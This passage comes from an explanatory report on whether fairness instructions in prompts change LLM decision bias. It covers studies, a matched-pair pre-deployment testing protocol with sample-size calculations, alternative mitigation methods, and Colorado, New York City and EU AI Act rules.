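The researchers calculated that if thinking changed the answers to the two versions independently, new flips would outnumber removed ones in all nine combinations, by even more than they actually did. For Qwen3-32B's income predictions, the calculation gives 744 new flips and 18 removed, while the actual numbers were about 362 and 75. Thinking could therefore produce the same imbalance by changing answers for reasons unrelated to gender or race. Even at temperature 0, a harmless rewording may change a chain of reasoning, and the study had no paraphrase control.

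Overall, the new flips were fairly balanced, with 1,638 in one direction and 1,870 in the other. But thinking did introduce a racial bias when the model QwQ-32B predicted reoffending. In 269 new flips, it predicted reoffending only for the non-white version, and in 82 only for the white version.

The researchers also prompted two ordinary models to reason before they answered, which created 614 flips and removed 82. In triage, the fairness prompt may also have led some models to reason before they chose a level, which could have raised the flip rate without any extra attention to gender.

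Reasoning doesn't always make models less fair. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) reports that reasoning substantially reduced the amount of biased code. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for older models. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias score from 61% to 73%, and reasoning combined with a fairness persona raised Claude 3 Haiku's from 36% to 49%. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to consider which attributes to avoid and why, the share of income programs biased by sex fell from 78% to 5%. The effect probably depends as much on what the prompt tells the model to reason about as on whether the model reasons at all.

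Prompting may also improve a model's answers without removing the underlying bias. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) found that step-by-step prompting balanced the behaviour of some groups of attention heads, but gender bias remained in the models' hidden representations.

### Blocking one route and leaving another open

An instruction can also fail because it addresses only part of the problem. In *Prompting Fairness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe two ways gender can affect a decision. The model can be influenced by text that states gender directly, such as the word "she", or by facts that seem neutral but that it associates with gender because of its training data, such as a person's occupation.

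In their example, a driver offers a teacher a lift "but she had an accident on the way", and the model has to identify who "she" is. The driver probably had the accident, but a model that associates teachers with women may pick the teacher. The instruction "Do not answer the question using gender information" discourages the model from using the pronoun's gender but doesn't change its associations with drivers and teachers, so gender can still affect the answer.

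Li and colleagues proposed two additions. One tells the model to assume that men and women are equally represented in both occupations. The other first asks a version of the question without any gendered words, about whether the driver or the teacher is more likely to have had the accident, and then includes the model's answer in the original question. They proved that if the instruction and both additions fully achieve their aims, the decision no longer depends on gender:

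Y ⊥ A | S = 1, PPC = 1

Y is the decision, A is the protected attribute and ⊥ means "is independent of". S = 1 represents how biased selection shaped the training data, and PPC = 1 means that the model properly takes the prompt into account. The proof doesn't show that any real prompt achieves these aims, so the team also tested the prompts. The table shows Claude 2's accuracy on sentences that fit or contradict a gender stereotype.

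| Prompt | Fits stereotype | Contradicts stereotype | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 92.1% | 67.6% | 24.6 |
| Don't use gender | 83.6% | 55.8% | 27.8 |
| Don't use gender, and assume equal numbers | 79.3% | 75.1% | 4.2 |
| All three | 79.9% | 78.9% | 1.0 |

On its own, the instruction not to use gender lowered accuracy on both kinds of sentence and slightly widened the gap. Chance could explain the widening, but the instruction clearly didn't close the gap. Adding the assumption of equal numbers closed most of it. With all three, Claude 2's average accuracy was almost the same as for the question alone, so it became less biased without getting worse at the task overall.

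Li and colleagues' approach worked less well when *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested it on several models, and substantial bias remained in some of them.

The same problem could arise in triage. A model told to ignore gender might still be quicker to interpret a woman's chest pain as anxiety, because its training data often described women's symptoms that way. The instruction would then leave an existing bias in place, as it did with DeepSeek. But the model could already make this association before the instruction was added, so the association can't by itself explain why Mistral's and GPT-4.1 Nano's flip rates roughly tripled or quadrupled.

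### Telling the explanations apart

The direction of the flips in the triage study helps narrow down the explanations. Pushing back can't easily explain Mistral's extra flips, which were evenly balanced, but added reasoning or general instability could. Pushing back could explain GPT-4.1 Nano's lean against men, but not most of its extra flips. The naming explanation could fit either model, because it allows for flips in favor of either gender.

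A fairly small experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could give a model the same cases with no instruction, a general request for fairness, and an instruction that names gender. For each version, they would have the model state its decision immediately in one run and reason first in another. Extra flips only when the instruction named gender would support the naming explanation, while extra flips only after reasoning would point to reasoning as the cause. Repeating each combination unchanged would show how many of the flips were noise.

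## Testing a fairness instruction on one model before deployment

A deployer needs to know whether one fairness instruction, in one prompt and on one model, improves decisions about its own cases, not why such instructions backfire in general. Researchers have already used most of the controls needed to test this, though usually in separate studies. The test below combines them.

### Cases, prompts and controls

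1. Take real cases from the organisation's records, in the format and length that the model will receive in use. Obvious test cases are a poor substitute, because newer models often recognise an audit.
2. Turn each case into a matched pair by changing the name, pronouns and stated gender, or the signals of another protected attribute, and nothing else. Leave out cases where the attribute is a legitimate factor, such as pregnancies.
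3. Prepare three prompts: the current one, the same prompt with the fairness instruction, and the same prompt with a neutral sentence of equal length in the same place. The neutral sentence might describe how the organisation stores its records. Every other word must stay the same, which was not so in the triage study.
4. With each prompt, send four inputs per case: the original, the swapped version, the original again, and a paraphrase that changes about as many words as the swap did.
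5. Run everything in random order over the same few days, with the server, settings and answer-reading software that the organisation will use in deployment.

The two runs of the original show how often the model's decisions change when the prompt stays the same, and the paraphrase shows how sensitive the model is to wording. Suppose the instruction doubles the flip rate. If the repeat and paraphrase rates rise by about as much, the instruction has made the model less stable in general. If only the flip rate rises, the model has become more responsive to gender. If the neutral sentence has the same effect as the instruction, the cause is the extra text rather than the fairness wording.

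The deployer should report the flip rate, direction ratio, group gap, accuracy and stated reasons together, because one can look good while another gets worse. Accuracy needs an outside standard, such as decisions by a panel of experienced staff. Reporting how often the model gives each answer also helps, since a model that puts everyone at level 1 has no flips. The fairest comparison of stated reasons uses pairs in which both versions got the same decision, and someone should check that the reasons cite information actually in the file.

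The deployer should set limits before anyone sees the results. Otherwise someone can easily pick a measure that improved and call the instruction a success. The limits below are examples for a yes-or-no decision, and an emergency department might want stricter ones.

| Measure | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Flip rate | The 95% interval for the change excludes a rise of 5 points or more |
| Direction ratio and group gap | The 95% interval for the gap stays within 2 points of zero |
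| Accuracy | Falls by no more than 2 points |
| Stated reasons | No reason is more than 5 points more common for one group |

An instruction that stays within every limit should also clearly improve at least one measure. If it changes nothing, it mainly leads staff to think they have dealt with the problem.

The limits apply to intervals because "no significant rise" is a very weak standard. A test with 20 pairs would hardly ever find a significant rise, so almost any instruction would pass.

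### How many pairs the test needs

By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a flip rate that changes from p₁ to p₂, with separate cases for each prompt, the number of pairs per prompt is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. For a rise from 10% to 15%, this gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 pairs. Using the same cases with every prompt usually reduces the number needed. If half of the original flips also occurred with the instruction, about 470 pairs would be enough.

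Direction needs a different calculation, because only flips provide any evidence about it. To detect that 55% of flips go against one group, when an unbiased model would split them evenly, the number of flips needed is

[1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / 0.05² ≈ 780

At a flip rate of 12%, a deployer needs about 6,500 pairs to get 780 flips. The other 88% of pairs provide no information about direction. A 55–45 split at that flip rate amounts to a gap between groups of only 1.2 percentage points.

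| What the test should detect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Flip rate rises from 10% to 15% | 680 per prompt |
| Flip rate rises from 10% to 20% | 200 per prompt |
| Flip rate rises from 12.7% to 34.3%, as Mistral's did in triage | 60 per prompt |
| 55–45 lean with one prompt, at a 12% flip rate | 6,500 |
| Lean of 2.15 to 1, as in DeepSeek's triage decisions, at a 12% flip rate | 470 |
| Instruction changes an even split to 55–45, at a 12% flip rate | 13,000 per prompt |

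The test in the last row is the hardest because it has to distinguish between two splits that are both uncertain. Few deployers could run it. They can still detect a strong lean, and they can reduce the number of pairs they need by choosing more borderline cases, which flip more often. If 30% of the chosen pairs flipped, 2,600 pairs would produce 780 flips. The flip rate in such a sample would be higher than the rate for ordinary cases, so the deployer would need to estimate the ordinary rate separately.

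The number of pairs also affects whether a test can show that a model meets the limits. If the flip rate is 10% both with and without the instruction, each measured on a separate set of 680 pairs, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −3.2 to +3.2 points, which excludes a 5-point rise. But with 680 pairs and a 12% flip rate, the interval for the group gap extends about 2.6 points either side of the estimate, so even a model with no measured gap would fail the 2-point limit. With 6,500 pairs, the interval extends about 0.8 points either side.

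### Why one wording is not enough

*Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2025) tested 26 open models on questions from BBQ in ten formats. The formats differed only in the task instruction, which two left out, and in whether the answer options had capital or small letters. The team subtracted each model's lowest score from its highest.

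Some models showed large differences between formats. On gender questions that the text didn't answer, the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B varied by 66 percentage points. Its bias score, on a scale from −100 to 100, varied by 15 points, and that of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B varied by 22. Adding four worked examples to the prompt reduced both bias-score ranges to about 2 points, but widened the range for some other models.

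The team also ranked the formats by bias score for each model and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.73 for the most similar pair of models and −0.64 for the least similar, so a format that lowered the score in one model could raise it in another.

In a preprint, Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024) tested 12 fairness instructions on 12 older models. Some instructions were general and others mentioned gender or occupations, and they were phrased as either orders or plain statements. The chat version of Llama 2 13B had a bias score of 4.1 without an instruction and between 1.0 and 5.3 with one, depending on the wording. Someone who tried only one wording could have concluded that instructions remove three-quarters of the bias or that they increase it by more than a quarter.

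Part of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that modern models are more robust than such results suggest, because rigid scoring methods miss correct answers in unexpected forms. When the researchers had a language model judge the answers instead, results varied much less between prompts. Hida and colleagues treated the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, the kind of method *Flaw or Artifact?* criticises. A deployer can largely avoid the problem by reading the model's decisions with its own production software. If that software misreads some answers, those errors belong in the test because they will also affect real people.

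A model's measured bias can also depend on whether the prompt asks about acceptance or rejection. In *DEFRAME*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) rewrote the 70 hypothetical decisions from Tamkin and colleagues so that "no" became the favourable answer. Gemma 3 12B favoured non-binary people over men by 0.22 in log-odds on the original questions, but favoured men over non-binary people by 0.25 on the reversed ones.

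A practical approach is to try about five wordings on 200 pairs each, choose the best, and test it fully on new cases. New cases are essential because the best of several results is partly luck. Even if none of the five wordings had an effect, there would be a 23% chance that at least one appeared to have a significant effect, assuming the tests were independent.

### When a result stops being valid

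A test result applies to the combination of model, server, settings and prompt that produced it. In both triage and mortgage lending, the same instruction helped some models and made others worse. A provider's update may change the result less than switching to a different model would, but the deployer can't know without testing.

Changing the server can also alter decisions, and so can editing other parts of the prompt, as Karvonen and Marks did when they added company details to their hiring test.

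Deployers should use a fixed, dated version of the model where the provider offers one, and store the exact prompt with the test results. Instead of repeating the full test after every change, they can run a standing set of 200 pairs. This would usually reveal a flip rate that had doubled from 10% to 20%, and they could run the full test if something looked wrong. The smaller check would miss small increases and mild leans, so the full test is still worth repeating when the provider replaces the model.

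### What to try if the instruction fails

Blinding is the simplest alternative, and it nearly eliminated Gemini's flips in triage. A deployer that runs an open model can also edit its activations, as Karvonen and Marks did. Three other methods don't change the model's weights but use more computation for each decision.

Cotta and Maddison (2024), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, average decisions over randomly altered attributes. The model first rewrites the case without the protected attribute. Software picks a value of the attribute at random, the model writes it into the case, and the model then makes its decision. The process usually runs three times, and the majority answer wins. The aim is a property called stratified invariance:

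P(Ŷ(z) = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ(z′) = y | S = s)

Ŷ(z) is the prediction the model would make if the person's attribute were z, and S is some other information about the person. Among people with the same S, changing the attribute must not change how often each prediction occurs. Cotta and Maddison prove that random replacement achieves this if the rewriting removes every trace of the original attribute and the new version is realistic, but a language model will do both imperfectly.

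In tests on nine tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, the method reduced bias in 23 of the 27 combinations of task and model. The best of six fairness instructions from Tamkin and colleagues did so in 14, about as many as expected by chance. On average, the method changed predictive performance by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the bias measure compares groups, so these results don't show whether individual decisions became more stable.

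If the records are structured, a simpler method is to have software create a male and a female version of every case, run both, and average the model's probabilities of a yes. Both members of a matched pair then produce the same two prompts, so only noise can make their final decisions differ. If the probabilities aren't available, the organisation can send cases with conflicting answers to a member of staff. The method doubles the number of model calls and does nothing about proxies for gender.

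The second method reduces the influence of biased reasoning. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, trained a small model to score reasoning for fairness. They collected 255,000 reasoning steps that Llama models wrote in answer to BBQ questions, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each step as biased or unbiased. For a new case, the main model produces 32 chains of reasoning, each ending in a decision. The small model scores every step, and chain k, with average score rₖ, gets the weight

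wₖ = exp(rₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / τ)

The decision with the most total weight wins. Lowering τ gives fair-looking chains more influence, and at a high τ the result is close to an ordinary majority vote. In one example, where the model predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, a chain that treated race as neutral scored 0.93 and one that cited race as a risk factor scored 0.70. At the τ of 0.2 that the team used for Llama models, the first chain counts about 3.2 times as much as the second.

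In predictions of reoffending, the gap between Black and white defendants' false-positive rates fell by 25% to 75% without a loss of accuracy. A fairness instruction helped in some tests but substantially reduced accuracy.

The method depends on bias appearing in the written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps in hiring even though the models' reasons never mentioned race, so a scorer would have little to detect there. The labels are also imperfect. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human judges on 75% of a sample of steps, while the judges agreed with each other on 88%. The model sometimes marked a step as biased just because the step mentioned a group.

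Lim and colleagues' method, DeFrame, needs only four calls to the model. The model answers the question, rewrites it with the opposite framing (for example, "who is bad at this?" instead of "who is good at this?"), writes a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and revises its first answer. Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method cut the average BBQ bias score by 93% and the difference in bias between framings by 92%.

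Those figures probably overstate how much DeFrame would help with real decisions. Lim and colleagues used only the BBQ questions whose correct answer is "unknown", so a model could do well by becoming more cautious, whereas a triage model has to choose a level. Much of the improvement also came from asking the model to revise its answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, self-revision alone reduced the disability bias score from 7.0 to 1.5, and the full method reduced it to 0.2. The improvement on the 70 hypothetical decisions is more encouraging. A deployer should test any of these methods on the same matched pairs as the instruction it replaces.

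### What the law requires

Colorado's new law on automated decisions does not require testing for bias. The state's 2024 AI law would have required organisations to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but a federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave its start date as 1 January 2027. California's rules on automated decisions take effect the same day.

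The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers systems that materially influence decisions in areas such as employment, lending and health care. Organisations that use such a system must tell people so. After an adverse decision, the organisation has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person affected can ask for human review where this is commercially reasonable. Health-care organisations covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA are largely exempt, except in employment decisions, so most of the act would not apply to a hospital's triage model.

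The act doesn't mention prompts, but several of its provisions seem broad enough to include them. Developers must notify deployers of material updates, which can include changes to software, model parameters and default settings. A fairness instruction built into a commercial screening product would plausibly count. Deployers must keep, for at least three years, the records needed to show compliance. These may include version identifiers, change logs and "documentation of material mitigation changes". A fairness instruction that an employer adds is a mitigation change in the ordinary sense of the words.

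Testing still has legal value in Colorado, because the act leaves discrimination law in place and does not allow the use of an automated system as a defence. A court can divide fault between developer and deployer. An employer that had tested its instruction could better show what it knew and did.

New York City's Local Law 144, adopted in 2021, requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have had the tools independently audited for bias within the past year. The audit compares selection rates between groups, so it measures something close to the group gap and would miss flips that cancel out. It covers the tool's actual results, including any effect of the prompt, but the prompt may have changed since the audit.

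The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring the kind of test described here. It classifies hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage as high-risk uses, and providers must test such systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. These duties apply to the whole system, including the prompt, and not just the underlying model. An organisation that turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, which might take only a prompt, can take on the provider's duties. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so deployers need to check which date applies.

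### The case against heavy testing

Businesses already object to lighter requirements than these. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado had not estimated the cost of its rules, and asked for at least 12 months to comply. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules. Neither side was discussing prompt testing, but a small firm could reasonably ask why adding one sentence to a prompt should require testing thousands of matched pairs.

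Model calls are usually affordable. With three prompts and four inputs per case, 680 pairs take 8,160 calls and 6,500 pairs take 78,000. If each call used 2,000 tokens at $2 per million, the smaller test would cost about $33 and the larger about $310. With a reasoning model that used 10,000 tokens per call at $10 per million, the two tests would cost about $820 and $7,800.

Staff time is likely to cost more, because someone has to get permission to use the records, check the pairs and paraphrases, and judge whether the decisions are right. A clinic or small employer may also have too few past cases for anything but the smallest tests.

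A vendor that sells a screening tool to 500 employers can run the large test once, on pooled cases, and publish the results with the exact prompt and model version. Each employer would still need a small check on its own cases, because its job descriptions become part of the prompt and may change the result.

The worst failures take the fewest calls to find. Testing 60 pairs per prompt would have given an 80% chance of detecting the rise in Mistral's flip rate. A small deployer would need 240 calls to run only the original and swapped versions, with and without the instruction. This test wouldn't reveal the cause or detect a mild lean, but it would be enough to decide against the instruction. A deployer that can't run even this test would do better to start with blinding, if it can remove the attribute without losing information it needs.
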